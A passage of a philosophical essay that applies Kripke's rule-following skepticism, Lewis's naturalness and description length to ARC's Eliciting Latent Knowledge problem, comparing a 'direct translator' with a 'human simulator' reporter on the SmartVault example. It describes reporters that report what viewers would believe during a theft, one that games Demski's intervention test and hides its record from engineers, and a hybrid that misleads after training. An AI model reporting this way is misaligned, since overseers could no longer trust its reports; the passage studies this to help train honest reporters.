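A word's history is another outside fact that might fix what it refers to. In *Naming and Necessity*, which predates the quus puzzle, Kripke described how parents name a baby and the name then passes from speaker to speaker, so that people who know almost nothing about the person can still refer to him. He suggested something similar for words such as "gold". Miller's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein and Kripke’s Causal-Historical Picture of Reference* examines two attempts to answer the skeptic with this picture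 and argues that both fail. Even if one succeeded, it might not extend to the reporter. Kripke thought that someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she learned it from. A reporter without intentions can't do this, so "diamond" in its answers would refer to diamonds only because people use and read the word that way.

### The loss function

The designers also express their aim in a formula that the training procedure can use. For a reporter that computes a function *f*, with *k* training cases and a label for each, a simple loss is the share of answers that differ from the labels:

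> L(f) = (number of cases in which f's output differs from the label) / k

In the two-bit vault, both D and "D or S" have zero loss on the two training states. The table shows what happens if the owners add one successful theft, so that *k* is 3.

| Who labels the theft | Label | Loss of D | Loss of "D or S" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the theft is left out, and *k* is 2) | None | 0 | 0 |
| A viewer who sees only the video | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
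| The operator who staged the theft | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

The labels, not the formula, favor one function over the other, because the formula is the same in every row. The formula also does not determine who should write the labels.

Someone might still treat the loss as a rule that the reporter ought to follow. The rule could be "match the label" or "match the truth, which the label records". If all the labels are true, these rules can differ only after training. There are no labels then, so "match the label" requires nothing until someone extends it to unlabeled cases. It could be extended to "match the label that a viewer would give", which fits the human simulator, or to "match the truth", which fits the direct translator. Choosing between them would require asking what the designers wanted the labels for, so the standard would again depend on the designers' intention.

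The loss also shapes the reporter causally, because training changes the weights to reduce it. But this causal role doesn't by itself make the loss a standard of correctness.

### Kripke's skeptical solution

A *straight solution*, in Kripke's terms, names a fact that settles what a speaker means. Kripke instead attempts a *skeptical solution*, which concedes that there is no such fact and argues that our ordinary talk of meaning never needed one. Miller notes that the skeptic has already searched the behavior and dispositions of the speaker's whole community. The community therefore can't supply a fact that the skeptic overlooked, and Kripke gives it a different role.

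Philosophers usually explain a sentence such as "Jones means addition by '+'" by its truth conditions, the circumstances that would make it true. Kripke asks instead in what circumstances people may assert it (its *assertibility conditions*) and how asserting it then is useful to them. People may say that Jones means addition if his answers agree with theirs in enough cases, especially simple ones. He can make mistakes, as long as he seems to be working in the same way as everyone else and rarely gives answers as bizarre as 5 for 68 + 57.

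Kripke uses the example of a grocer to explain why the practice is useful. A customer hands the grocer a slip reading "five red apples", and the grocer recites the numerals up to five, taking one apple for each. Customers benefit from knowing which grocers count as they do. The community also makes correction possible. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the argument, a Robinson Crusoe who has been alone on an island since birth may feel sure that "green" applies to some object, but he can check this only against his own confidence. In a community, other speakers could disagree with him, which would give grounds for saying he had made a mistake.

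Wright compares the skeptical solution to Hume's treatment of morals, on which moral judgments project our feelings onto the world instead of describing moral facts. Similarly, someone who says that Jones means addition would not be stating a fact about Jones. Wright also points out that accepting the skeptical argument does not commit anyone to the skeptical solution, since a person could instead conclude that all talk of meaning is empty.

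### The community that the simulator predicts

Under Kripke's conditions, people who have trained either reporter may say that its 1 means "the diamond is in the room". Both reporters agree with them in every simple case. During a successful theft, everyone can still see a diamond on the screen. The human simulator outputs 1, in agreement with the viewers, but the direct translator outputs 0, and the viewers would correct it. Kripke's solution therefore seems to make the human simulator correct, because the community whose agreement matters consists of the people whose beliefs it predicts. Even its mistakes count in its favor, because they are the mistakes that people make, and it reaches them by modeling how people reason.

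One reply is that Kripke does not offer a definition of the right answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on his account, shared inclinations are grounds for saying what someone means but do not constitute a fact about meaning. Its summary of the community's condition does look like a definition, since it says that "green" applies to an object if and only if other people are inclined to apply it. But if the right answer were by definition the one that most people would give, the account would be a dispositional theory about a group. Simon Blackburn's objection to the community view, that a community's dispositions are as finite as an individual's, would then apply directly.

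Another reply starts from how people use the phrase "in the room". When they discover a theft, they say that the diamond was already gone while they were admiring it on the screen, not that it was in the room until they found out. The table separates their first verdicts from those they give after someone opens the vault.

| State | First verdict, from the video | Verdict after opening the vault | Direct translator | Human simulator |
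|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room, no screen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diamond, no screen | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Successful theft | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Diamond behind a screen | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The later verdicts match the direct translator in every state. A community that opens the vault can describe the human simulator as a speaker who means what the community means but was wrong about the diamond. This improves on the simple dispositional theory, under which the simulator was never wrong.

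The improvement depends on somebody opening the vault, because otherwise the only verdicts are the first ones. A defender of Kripke could appeal to what people would say if they looked, but that relies on their dispositions under favorable conditions, and someone has to decide which conditions count as favorable. A reporter that simulated investigators instead of viewers would also match the later verdicts.

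If no investigation could uncover the tampering, the community is in Crusoe's position. As Blackburn objects, whatever seems right to either of them is right. People can answer that they have never used "in the room" to mean "where we would all agree it is", and that everybody can be wrong at once. I think most speakers would accept this answer, but it assumes that their words have a definite application to a case nobody could check. The skeptic disputes that assumption, and Kripke's solution does not justify it.

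The grocer example has a similar limit. His customers check a few of his counts and rely on the rest. This is safe because people who count alike in easy cases nearly always count alike in harder ones. The owners of the vault want to rely on their reporter in the same way, but both candidates pass the easy cases. The owners could therefore satisfy the assertibility conditions and still be unable to rely safely on reports they haven't checked, which is the benefit that makes the practice worth having.

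Kripke's solution also faces a more general objection, because the condition for saying that Jones means addition is itself a rule. Someone who seems to follow the condition above could instead be following one that matches it until 2040 and then requires Jones to disagree with everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this problem for theories on which talk of meaning has some purpose other than stating facts. Such talk still has conditions of correct use. If nothing determines those conditions, the solution has no definite content, and if some fact does, the skeptic was wrong to say that there are no such facts. Wright also doubts that the skeptical solution is coherent.

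### Meaning without reduction

Kripke's skeptic demands that facts about meaning consist of something else, such as facts about behavior or experience. Many philosophers reject this demand. On a *non-reductive* view, facts about meaning exist, but nobody can explain them without already appealing to meaning.

In 1989 Boghossian accepted a non-reductive view of meaning and described meaning as independent of anyone's judgment about it. He thought the skeptic could not just call irreducible facts about meaning mysterious, but had to prove that no satisfactory account of how people know them is possible, and had not done so. He placed the irreducible facts in thought because he found it implausible that marks and sounds have meanings that nothing else explains.

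If that is right, a reporter with no thoughts has no meaning of its own, and its answers mean whatever people's thoughts make them mean. A reporter with thoughts would be harder to assess. In later work Boghossian argued that if meaning is determinate, it does not *supervene* on other facts, which means that it could differ even if all the other facts were the same. Two reporters could then have the same weights and surroundings but mean different things by 1. Engineers who examined the whole network could know every output it would give, but they would still not have established what it meant.

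Wright also rejects reduction, but he gives judgment a larger role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a person's best judgment about what she intends determines what she intends, and he extends this to meaning. He wants to explain why people can usually say what they mean without studying their own behavior. His account is encouraging for the designers because it implies that if they judge, after careful thought and with no special reason for doubt, that they wanted reports about the diamond and not about the viewer, that was their intention.

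Wright's account helps much less with the reporter, because it treats judgment as a basic notion, without further analysis, and so gives no test of whether a network makes judgments. Engineers could ask the reporter what it means by 1, but a human simulator would give the answer people expect, "that the diamond is in the room", and a direct translator might say the same. The answer would be evidence about the reporter's meaning only if we already had reason to treat it as a sincere judgment.

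Wright and Boghossian both came to think that non-reductive views also fail to explain how a rule guides anyone. Suppose that following a rule means accepting it, recognizing that the present case falls under it, and inferring what to do. Boghossian argues that inferring is itself following a rule, so each act of following a rule would require another. Wright concludes that nothing really guides us in the most basic cases. Miller replies that a trained person applies a rule without inference, because she has learned to take part in a custom.

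A reporter's weights turn its input into an output without consulting a statement of any rule. If Wright is right about basic cases, people do something comparable, so the fact that a network consults no rule does not show that it cannot follow one. Miller's reply is more demanding, because the training he has in mind is training in a practice, which he describes in terms that already involve meaning. Adjusting weights to reduce a loss is not obviously training of this kind, even though engineers call it training.

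Hannah Ginsborg looks for a middle way between reductive and non-reductive accounts of meaning. On her view, a person means something by a word if she is disposed to use it in certain ways and takes those uses to be appropriate, even if she has no rule in mind that makes them so. A child who continues 2, 4, 6 with 8 could feel that 8 fits what came before without being able to state the rule "add 2". Ginsborg calls this sense of fit *primitive normativity*, and holds that the correct uses of a word are the ones the speaker is disposed to regard as appropriate. Her critics object that a pattern of uses that feel appropriate is still consistent with several meanings, just as a pattern of plain dispositions is.

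A network's disposition on any given input is easy to establish, but it is unclear what would count as the network taking its outputs to be appropriate. Engineers could train it to print "appropriate" or "inappropriate" after each answer, but that would only add another output for the skeptic to interpret. If the reporter has no such attitude, then on Ginsborg's view it means nothing by its answers. If a human simulator did have the attitude, and took its answer of 1 during a theft to be appropriate, then 1 would be correct by its own standard, and the owners would have to use their own standard to call it wrong.

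Robert Brandom puts the norms in social practice instead. People who make a claim take on commitments that others hold them to. The owners could treat an output of 1 as a commitment that anyone who opens the vault will find a diamond, and a human simulator would break that commitment during a theft. This gives a clear standard even for a system with no intentions, if it is enough that people treat the system as committed. Brandom's critics doubt that such a practice picks out one meaning over its rivals.

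### Translation into a shared language

Abram Demski, a researcher who has worked on ELK, asks what makes a translation between two observers correct. He starts from the idea that a true belief corresponds to reality. But Alice has no access to reality apart from her own beliefs, so in practice she judges whether Bob's beliefs are true by comparing them with hers. To do this, they first need a common way of stating their beliefs. What is on Alice's left may be on Bob's right, but both can translate their descriptions into "to the west" and work out from that where to look. Demski calls "on my left" a first-person description and "to the west" a third-person one.

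The predictor's state is also a first-person description, formed to forecast what one camera will show. On this account, the reporter's task is to translate that description into the language people share. The account requires observers to share a language, but not to agree in their answers as Kripke's speakers must. Alice and Bob can use "to the west" in the same way and still disagree about whether the diamond is there. We can therefore say what is wrong with the human simulator without deciding what it intends. It answers in the shared language, but it states the viewer's belief when the owners asked for the predictor's.

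In a more exact version, the shared perspective is a probability distribution over events. These include the events people ask about and every step of the predictor's computation. The translation of a predictor's state is the probability of each event that people can understand, given that state:

> Pr(the diamond is in the room | the predictor's state)

Suppose the distribution covers 1,000 equally likely situations and the predictor enters a certain state in 50 of them. If the diamond is in the room in 2 of those 50, the state translates as a 4 percent probability that the diamond is there, whatever the video shows.

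Demski regards this as a target for other proposals to approximate, and points out several difficulties. The distribution has to connect the predictor's states with diamonds even if the predictor describes the world in terms that people lack, so whoever constructs it must already have solved a translation problem. Calculating over so many possible worlds looks intractable. A distribution that reflects every consequence of the predictor's state might also include information that the predictor has not computed, and so does not know.

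He also considers using the distribution people would arrive at if they could think about the predictor for as long as they liked. If another reporter were better, and people could come to see why, they would take its advice and their distribution would include it. They could therefore never have good reason to trust a reporter that beat this standard. The owners' considered judgment is then the final standard for trusting a reporter, though an answer that meets it could still be false.

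In another of his proposals, the reporter must not only answer questions but also be able to change the predictor's state so that the predictor reasons as if a different answer were true. People then question the reporter about the changed state without telling it that anything has changed, and penalize answers that do not fit the change. In the two-bit vault, they could start with a diamond in plain view and ask for a state in which the diamond is gone but the video is the same. A direct translator sets D to 0, and when it later reads D it answers 0. A simple human simulator reads the video and answers 1, which the questioners know is wrong because they asked for the diamond to be gone.

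Demski gives a counterexample. When people request a change, a reporter could leave most of the predictor's state alone and record the request in one part of it. When questioned, it would read the record and work out what a person who knew about the requested change would believe. It would pass the test by answering 0. In a real theft, nobody would have made a request, so the reporter would find no record and answer 1. Demski notes that engineers might catch such a reporter because it looks in the same place whatever the question. The reporter could avoid detection by scattering the record across the predictor's state.

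## Whether simplicity can make one function the one meant

Addition seems simpler than quus. Its definition has one line instead of two and mentions neither 57 nor 5. An opponent of the skeptic may therefore say that the speaker meant addition because it is the simplest function that fits her past answers. Scientists also prefer simple theories, so this reply does not seem to be special pleading.

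Kripke rejects the appeal to simplicity. He mentions that simplicity is hard to define and that a Martian might find quus simpler than addition, but he does not rest his case on either point. His objection is that simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses only when there is a fact for them to be right about. If two hypotheses about electrons fit all the experiments, physicists may reasonably choose the simpler one, because they cannot see electrons and must rely on indirect evidence. A being who could see electrons would not need that evidence. But according to the skeptic, even a being who could see everything about the speaker would find nothing that made it true that she meant addition rather than quus. If the skeptic is right, simplicity cannot be evidence that she meant addition, because there is no fact about which function she meant.

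### Simplicity as part of what meaning is

This answer works against anyone who treats simplicity as evidence of what a speaker means, but simplicity could instead determine what the speaker means. In an auction, being the highest makes a bid the winner under the rules, rather than being evidence that it has won. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes a claim of this kind among the candidates that the skeptic rejects. On this view, "plus" means plus because that is the simplest hypothesis about what the speaker means, and its being the simplest *constitutes* the fact that the speaker means plus.

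A hypothesis about what she means is right or wrong only if she means something, so this wording risks a circle. The circle disappears if we compare functions instead:

> By "+", a speaker means the simplest function that fits her use of "+".

Kripke's all-seeing being would need simplicity to apply this definition. It would look at the speaker's answers, rank the functions that fit them by simplicity, and find addition at the top. Kripke's answer therefore doesn't defeat the definition, and his process of elimination may not rule it out either. As Boghossian describes that process, it covers how the speaker has used the sign, how she is disposed to use it, and what has passed through her mind. It doesn't cover the fact that addition is simpler than quus, because that isn't a fact about her.

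The definition also avoids two problems with dispositional accounts. Addition covers numbers too large for anyone to add in a lifetime, and if "fits" allows for a few errors, a speaker who sometimes forgets to carry can still mean addition.

The skeptic can invent a measure called "quimplicity", by which quus is the simplest function that fits, and ask why meaning depends on simplicity rather than on quimplicity. If the defender cites a further fact, he will ask the same kind of question about that fact. If she says that simplicity is just what counts, he will call this mysterious. That charge is weak by itself, because every account of what something consists in stops somewhere. But her account needs something definite to stop at, and it would have nothing if there were no objective measure of simplicity.

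### Putnam's argument and Lewis's answer

The philosopher David Lewis developed the best-known view of this type in response to an argument by Putnam. Suppose someone believes that the diamond is in the room and the egg is in the garage, when in fact the diamond is in the garage and the egg is in the room. Both of her beliefs are false, but both of her sentences would be true if "the diamond" referred to the egg and "the egg" to the diamond.

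A larger theory also includes claims such as that diamonds scratch glass and that eggs break, so the reinterpretation has to extend to "scratch" and "break". It can, as implied by Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent theory stated in standard (first-order) logic is true in some *model*, a collection of objects with relations among them. The objects can be anything, such as numbers. If the world contains the right number of things, we can pair each object in the model with a thing in the world. If each word then refers to whatever is paired with its referent in the model, every sentence of the theory is true of the world.

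Putnam applied this to an ideal theory, one that fits every observation and has every virtue people look for. If the correct interpretation is whichever one makes the theory true, an ideal theory can't be false unless the world contains the wrong number of things, yet most people think it could be false anyway. One might object that "diamond" refers to the things that cause people to say "diamond", whether or not this makes their theory true. Putnam replied that this objection just adds another sentence to the theory, which a suitable reinterpretation of "cause" makes true as well.

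Lewis, in *Putnam's Paradox*, accepts part of the picture. On the view he calls global descriptivism, as Stalnaker (2004) explains in *Lewis on Intentionality*, the correct interpretation of a person's total theory is the admissible one that comes closest to making it true. Admissibility matters because Lewis holds that some things are more *eligible* than others to be what a word refers to, regardless of what anyone says about them. This constraint is not another sentence that needs interpreting. It is supposed to limit interpretations the way gravity limits which bridges will stand, even if the engineers' handbook never mentions gravity.

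Eligibility depends on *naturalness*. Lewis would count negative charge as much more natural than the property of being either negatively charged or part of a spoon, to use an example from Dorr and Hawthorne's *Naturalness*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* draws the same kind of contrast between green and grue, and between addition and quus. On the usual reading of Lewis, which Weatherson (2013) reports in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, a predicate means the most natural property that is mostly consistent with how people use it. If addition is more natural than quus and both fit a speaker's use of "+", she means addition.

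### Objections to naturalness

Philosophers disagree about whether there is such a thing as naturalness. According to *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, the distinction between natural and unnatural properties is more or less primitive, although one could try to explain it by universals or resemblance. Van Fraassen (1997), in another paper called *Putnam's Paradox*, calls Lewis's position "anti-nominalism" because it holds that classes are real and that some are natural and others arbitrary. Dorr and Hawthorne report that some philosophers have embraced the notion enthusiastically, while others consider it a grave turn for the worse. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* proposes ways to rebuild several of Lewis's theories, including his account of reference, without perfectly natural properties.

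Lewis's own defense of the distinction, in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), was that science already depends on it. His example is the discovery that neutrinos are not all alike. The surprise was that a *natural* property distinguishes some neutrinos from others. Any two things belong to different classes, so a difference in class alone would not have been news. Lewis thinks physicists discover natural properties and laws of nature together.

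Addition is not a property of particles, so it is less clear that physics can show it to be natural. A defender could reply that physical laws involve addition. For example, the total charge of two bodies is the sum of their charges, and no known law replaces this total with 5 when one of the charges reaches 57 units. This is some reason to count addition as more natural than quus, but only for someone who already accepts that we can learn what is natural from physical laws.

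Even if naturalness exists, it may favor the wrong meanings. Before the nineteenth century, nobody knew that the stones people called "jade" were two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Each mineral is presumably more natural than the property of being one or the other. If naturalness had outweighed use, "jade" would have meant only one of them, and people would have been wrong to call the other "jade". But we say that the word applied to both. Use must therefore sometimes outweigh naturalness, and Lewis's theory needs a way to determine when.

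J. R. G. Williams raised a more general difficulty in 2007. He argued that if the world is complex enough and a language simple enough, Lewis's constraint could give the words definite but incorrect referents. A simple language rules out few interpretations and a complex world offers many candidates, so a highly eligible interpretation might make every sentence true without being the one speakers intend. Weatherson replies that this challenge does not apply to Lewis's theory when it is correctly interpreted. He regards "use plus naturalness" as a fallible rule of thumb, not as Lewis's actual theory of meaning. Drobňák describes Weatherson's alternative, in which a candidate's naturalness depends on how much evidence a person needs to form a belief. Whatever Lewis thought, the usual reading of him remains the clearest example of a view on which something like simplicity helps to constitute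 meaning.

### Description length and the invariance theorem

A definition of simplicity from computer science promises to avoid these disputes. Choose a programming language A. The *description length* of a function *f* in A, written K_A(f), is the number of bits in the shortest A program that computes *f*. The choice of language affects the number, but only up to a point. For any two general-purpose programming languages A and B, there is a constant *c* such that

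> |K_A(f) − K_B(f)| ≤ c, for every function f

This is the *invariance theorem*, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed in the 1960s. To prove it, take an interpreter, written in A, that runs programs written in B. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest B program for *f* gives an A program for *f*. The A program is longer than the B program by the length of the interpreter, which is the same whatever *f* is. An interpreter for A written in B gives the bound in the other direction, and *c* is the length of the longer interpreter.

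Whether this helps against quus depends on the size of *c*. Suppose two languages are identical except that one has a short command for addition and the other has a short command for quus. The lengths below are invented.

| Function | Length in the plus language | Length in the quus language |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 8 bits | 150 bits |
| Quus | 50 bits | 8 bits |

In the plus language, a program for quus has to check whether either number reaches 57. In the quus language, a program for addition can work column by column, because single digits and carries never reach 57, so quus gives their true sum. The built-in function is the simpler one in each language. The theorem still holds, but the program for addition differs in length by 142 bits between the two languages, so *c* is at least 142. In the plus language, the program for addition is only 42 bits shorter than the one for quus.

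Changing languages can add up to *c* bits to one function's length and subtract up to *c* bits from the other's. The theorem therefore guarantees that two languages rank a pair of functions in the same order only if the functions' lengths in one of the languages differ by more than 2*c*, which here would be at least 284 bits.

Description length does exclude many rivals in every language. There are only 1,023 programs shorter than ten bits. In the ten-bit vault with 1,000 labeled states, about 16.8 million functions fit the labels, so all but at most 1,023 need ten bits or more, whichever language we use. A variant of quus with a long enough list of arbitrary exceptions will also be longer than addition in both of the languages above. But Kripke's quus departs from addition according to one short rule, so a modest change of language is enough to make it shorter than addition.

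Goodman's argument about "grue" and "bleen" made the same point about predicates. Kowalenko (2003), in *The Goodman-Kripke Paradox*, recounts Goodman's exchange with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that predictions should use only purely qualitative properties, which excludes "grue". Goodman answered that whether a property can be analyzed into parts, like whether a body is in motion, depends on a frame of reference. Kowalenko applies this to arithmetic by modifying Kripke's quus and pairing it with "quinus", a counterpart for subtraction. In a language where these two are basic, plus and minus look complex.

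Kowalenko grants that people would find it almost impossible to do serious mathematics in such a language. He suggests that the difficulty comes from how we find it natural to go on, not from the complexity of the concepts of quus and quinus themselves. A defender of simplicity could accept this and measure length in the speaker's own internal language. A creature that found quus easier than addition might then mean quus, and that result is not absurd. But the defender would have to say which operations are basic in a person's brain, and Kripke's argument about machines gives reason to doubt that any physical fact settles that.

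Lewis met the same problem in his theory of laws, which holds that the laws of nature are the regularities in the best system of truths about the world. The best system balances simplicity against the amount of information it contains. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, he shows that a bad choice of vocabulary can make any system trivially simple. For a system S, introduce a predicate F that applies to all and only the things in worlds where S is true. The single axiom "everything is F" then captures all of S. Lewis therefore requires the axioms to use only words for perfectly natural properties. He admits that it is still hard to say what makes a formulation simple, but thinks it would be impossible if all vocabularies were equally good.

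Appealing to naturalness would also select a language for measuring description length, probably one in which addition has a shorter description than quus. But the ranking would then depend on naturalness instead of the invariance theorem, so it would not help someone who turned to description length because she doubted that naturalness exists.

### Truth and human belief in the vault

The simplicity of the reporter's two candidate functions also depends on vocabulary. In the two-bit vault, D stands for the diamond, S for the screen and V for a diamond in the video. X is 1 if exactly one of D and S is 1. The predictor might store its information in any of these terms. The table gives each reporter's formula, which uses "and", "or" and "not" to combine what the predictor stores.

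| The predictor stores | Direct translator | Human simulator | Shorter formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| D and S | D | D or S | Direct translator |
| D, S and V | D | V | Neither |
| X and S | (X or S) and not (X and S) | X or S | Human simulator |

The predictor in the last row has as much information as the one in the first and differs only in its concepts, but that difference makes the human simulator's formula shorter. The comparison also depends on which connectives are basic. If "exactly one of" had its own symbol, the two formulas in the last row would have the same length.

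In a real vault, both reporters need to understand the question, so that part doesn't affect which is simpler. The direct translator also needs a map from the predictor's concepts to ours. The map might be short if the predictor has something like a concept of a diamond, and very long if it represents the room in terms that no person uses. The human simulator needs a model of how people draw conclusions from video. That model would be long if built from scratch, but might require only a short addition if the predictor already models people to forecast their actions. Neither reporter is clearly simpler, so we can't assume that the complexity penalty ARC proposes would favor the direct translator.

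Description length offers a way to decide when an output counts as an error. The reporter in the earlier example matched the truth in 97 of 100 cases and human belief in 90. We could describe its answers by giving a program for a function and listing the cases that depart from it. There are 161,700 ways to choose three cases from 100, so it takes about 17 bits to specify which three. Ten exceptions take about 44 bits. The description that uses the truth is therefore shorter unless the program for human belief is at least 27 bits shorter than the program for the truth.

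A plain list of the answers takes 100 bits. The description in terms of truth is shorter if its program takes less than about 83 bits. If it is the shortest description, we have a reason to call the three misses errors without assuming what the reporter was trying to do. But 27 bits is less than four characters of ordinary text, and a small change in the programming language could make the description in terms of human belief the shorter one.

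Lewis's theory would compare the properties themselves, not how the predictor stores them. The presence of a diamond is presumably more natural than a state that would lead a viewer to believe a diamond is present, which involves cameras, human eyesight and human habits of thought. If a human simulator's answers fit the presence of a diamond well enough, Lewis could say that its output of 1 means the diamond is in the room, and that this output is mistaken during a theft. But like any outside standard, this one would not predict the reporter's outputs.

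### Translators that make the teacher right

Putnam's argument has a counterpart in the discussion of ELK. One contributor argues that the owners would still have a problem even if training were certain to produce an honest translator, because training must also find the dictionary that the translator uses to connect words with features of the predictor's internal state. An honest translator reports whatever is true of that state according to its dictionary, and never changes an answer to please anyone.

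All the feedback comes from the human teacher. A translator between two human languages can use pairs of phrases that speakers of both have approved, but the predictor cannot approve or reject a translation. Training therefore selects for a dictionary that makes the teacher's answers true. Many dictionaries may do this, including scrambled ones that connect "diamond" with the predictor's representation of eggs. Scrambled dictionaries become more likely as the predictor grows while the set of answers stays the same size, much as one would expect from Williams's objection to Lewis.

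More data and a preference for simple dictionaries would remove many of these. Two sorts of translator might survive:

- A *second-hand simulator* connects the teacher's words with the predictor's own model of what people believe.
- A *Gödelizer* works out what the teacher would say and then constructs a dictionary that makes it true, as logicians construct models for sets of sentences.

Under one possible dictionary for the vault, "the diamond is in the room" is true when V is 1. A translator using this dictionary reads V during a theft and answers 1. By its dictionary, that answer faithfully reports the predictor's state, but the translator's answers are exactly those of a human simulator. Each of the sixteen functions of D and S is honest translation under some dictionary. Requiring honesty therefore excludes none of these functions until someone specifies the right dictionary.

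Christiano and colleagues define the direct translator by a *correct* mapping from the predictor's concepts to ours, so the argument does not show that this reporter would behave badly. It does show that much of the problem is specifying which mapping is correct. The contributor also claims that training will favor the wrong dictionaries by default, because they match the teacher's labels better. This is plausible if the teacher makes mistakes in training. If all the labels are true, the intended dictionary fits them perfectly, and no other dictionary can fit them better.

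A reporter is also more constrained than the theories in Putnam's argument, which need to be true of only one world. If a single dictionary has to work for thousands of different predictor states, most scrambled dictionaries will fail. A Gödelizer avoids this test by making a new dictionary for each question. If engineers could enforce a rule against changing the dictionary, it would exclude the Gödelizer but not the dictionary that uses V, which is fixed and short.

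The contributor suggests training the reporter on the judgments of experts who study the predictor's internal workings, so that the reporter's dictionary has to fit the structure of those workings. The reporter would copy the experts' systematic mistakes, but training would at least push it to use what is inside the predictor. Another suggestion is to use history, as Kripke's account of names does. Engineers could record when each feature first appears during training and what it responds to, then follow it as the network develops. In the vault, this might not be enough. If the predictor first learned from videos without screens, one feature could serve for both the diamond and its image. If that feature split in two when screens appeared, the engineers would have to decide which of the two the word "diamond" now referred to.

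## Simplicity and speed penalties for training an honest reporter

The owners of the SmartVault can use simplicity without deciding what a finished reporter means. They can build it into training, so that when two reporters answer equally well, training favors the cheaper one. Christiano and colleagues describe several ways to do this, each with a case in which it would fail. For a reporter R, the quantity to minimize is

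> J(R) = L(R) + λ · C(R)

L is the question-answering loss, C is a cost such as size or running time, and λ is the weight on that cost. If the direct translator and the human simulator both answer every training question correctly, L is zero for both, so the one with the lower cost has the lower J for any positive λ. Training will favor that one if it finds the reporter with the lowest J, but gradient descent does not guarantee this.

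If developers knew that their penalty favored the honest reporter, their strategy would not be indifferent, and Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem would not apply to it.

### Penalizing complexity

The complexity penalty is larger for reporters that need a longer description to specify. ARC's sample code uses the sum of the reporter's squared weights, though ARC notes in a footnote that this is probably not the most realistic choice.

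The penalty looks promising because a map from the predictor's concepts to human ones might be shorter than a full model of how people think. ARC's counterexample is a very large predictor. The human simulator's penalty depends only on the human model, while the translator's penalty can grow with the predictor. Suppose, hypothetically, that the human simulator's penalty is 10,000 units and the translator's is 50 units for each concept the predictor uses. The translator then has the larger penalty once the predictor uses more than 200 concepts.

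| Concepts in the predictor | Direct translator | Human simulator | Cheaper reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,000 | 10,000 | Direct translator |
| 200 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Neither |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 | Human simulator |

The owners could train a separate reporter for a single question, as ARC suggests. If that cut the translator's complexity to 5 units per concept, the simulator would still be simpler for predictors with more than 2,000 concepts, instead of 200. The simulator might also become simpler by re-using the predictor's own model of people. If its complexity fell to 1,000 units, the translator (at 50 units per concept) would be simpler only for predictors with fewer than 20 concepts. ARC does not focus on this possibility, because a simulator that models people from scratch can already be simpler than the translator.

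It is less certain that the translation really gets longer in this way. ARC imagines a predictor that represents the world in terms of low-level physics and a reporter that must report how many people are in a room. Each layer between the two descriptions (rigid bodies, molecules, atoms, fields) could make the translation longer. Christiano and his coauthors admit that the example is not very realistic and that the layers cannot go on forever.

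ARC gives a more exact example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three simple rules. The predictor tracks individual cells. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each large block of the grid, and they think in terms of objects, such as one that moves diagonally. To report whether such an object is present, the translator needs the object's exact cell pattern, while the simulator needs only the people's rules for how objects behave. If the objects were ten times larger, the patterns would take about ten times as long to describe, but ARC assumes that the rules would grow more slowly. For large enough objects, the simulator could therefore be simpler than the translator. The example shows that the order can reverse, but not how often this would happen in real networks.

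### Errors in the labels

Mistaken labels that the simulator copies count only against the translator, so the penalty has to outweigh them. Let *e* be the share of such labels, and *n* the number of concepts in the predictor. With the costs in the table, J is e + 50λn for the translator and 10,000λ for the simulator. The translator has the lower J when

> e < λ(10,000 − 50n)

If λ is 0.000001 and the predictor has 100 concepts, the right-hand side is 0.005, so the translator stays ahead with up to five such mistakes per thousand labels. With 150 concepts, the limit falls to 2.5 per thousand. With 200 or more, the translator is not ahead even if the labels are perfect.

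A larger λ widens the margin, but it also favors reporters that do very little. Suppose half the correct answers are 1. A reporter that always outputs 1 incurs almost no penalty and has a loss of 0.5. With 100 concepts and perfect labels, this useless reporter scores better than the translator once λ exceeds 0.0001.

ARC treats labeling errors as secondary for a related reason. A training method that favors the translator when the labels are perfect will also tolerate some mistakes, but a method without that preference could fail even on perfect labels. To reduce the damage from errors, the owners could count an answer as wrong only if it is unambiguously worse than an alternative. They could train an AI critic to point out how a labeler might be mistaken, then leave out the doubtful cases. They could also recheck the few labels that have an unusually large effect on the reporter.

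### Penalizing computation time

Another penalty increases with the time the reporter takes to answer. The human simulator has to run inference in the human model even for a single question, while the translator can look up something the predictor has already computed.

A large predictor causes trouble here as well. ARC gives the example of a predictor with 10¹³ variables. The translator might need to look at a great many of them to answer almost any question. If the simulator could reason perfectly within the smaller human model, its running time would not depend on the predictor's size, so it would be faster than the translator if the predictor were large enough.

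But perfect reasoning is usually infeasible, because working backward from observations to their causes can be extremely hard. If the camera showed an encrypted message, recovering the original text could take far too long. A simulator therefore has to approximate, and its answers improve as it spends more time. The translator can re-use inference the predictor has already done, and a bigger predictor has done more of it, so the translator might keep its advantage.

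This argument fails if the training questions are easy. Suppose the translator takes 20 milliseconds on any question, while the simulator takes 5 on an easy question and 100 on a hard one. A hybrid reporter simulates on easy questions and translates on hard ones. The table gives average times in milliseconds, assuming the hybrid classifies each question instantly.

| Share of hard questions | Direct translator | Human simulator | Hybrid |
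|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| 10% | 20 | 14.5 | 6.5 |
| 30% | 20 | 33.5 | 9.5 |

Adding hard questions eventually makes the translator faster than the simulator, but not faster than the hybrid. The hybrid would be dangerous after training, because it would give the viewer's answer about a theft that looked like an easy case. ARC therefore also requires that translating be a more efficient way to save time than any other change to the simulator.

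The hard questions also have to be ones the translator gets right. Both reporters might fail on an encrypted message, for example. The owners need cases that are hard to work out from the video but easy for someone who knows what happened. A person who staged the tampering herself could label such cases.

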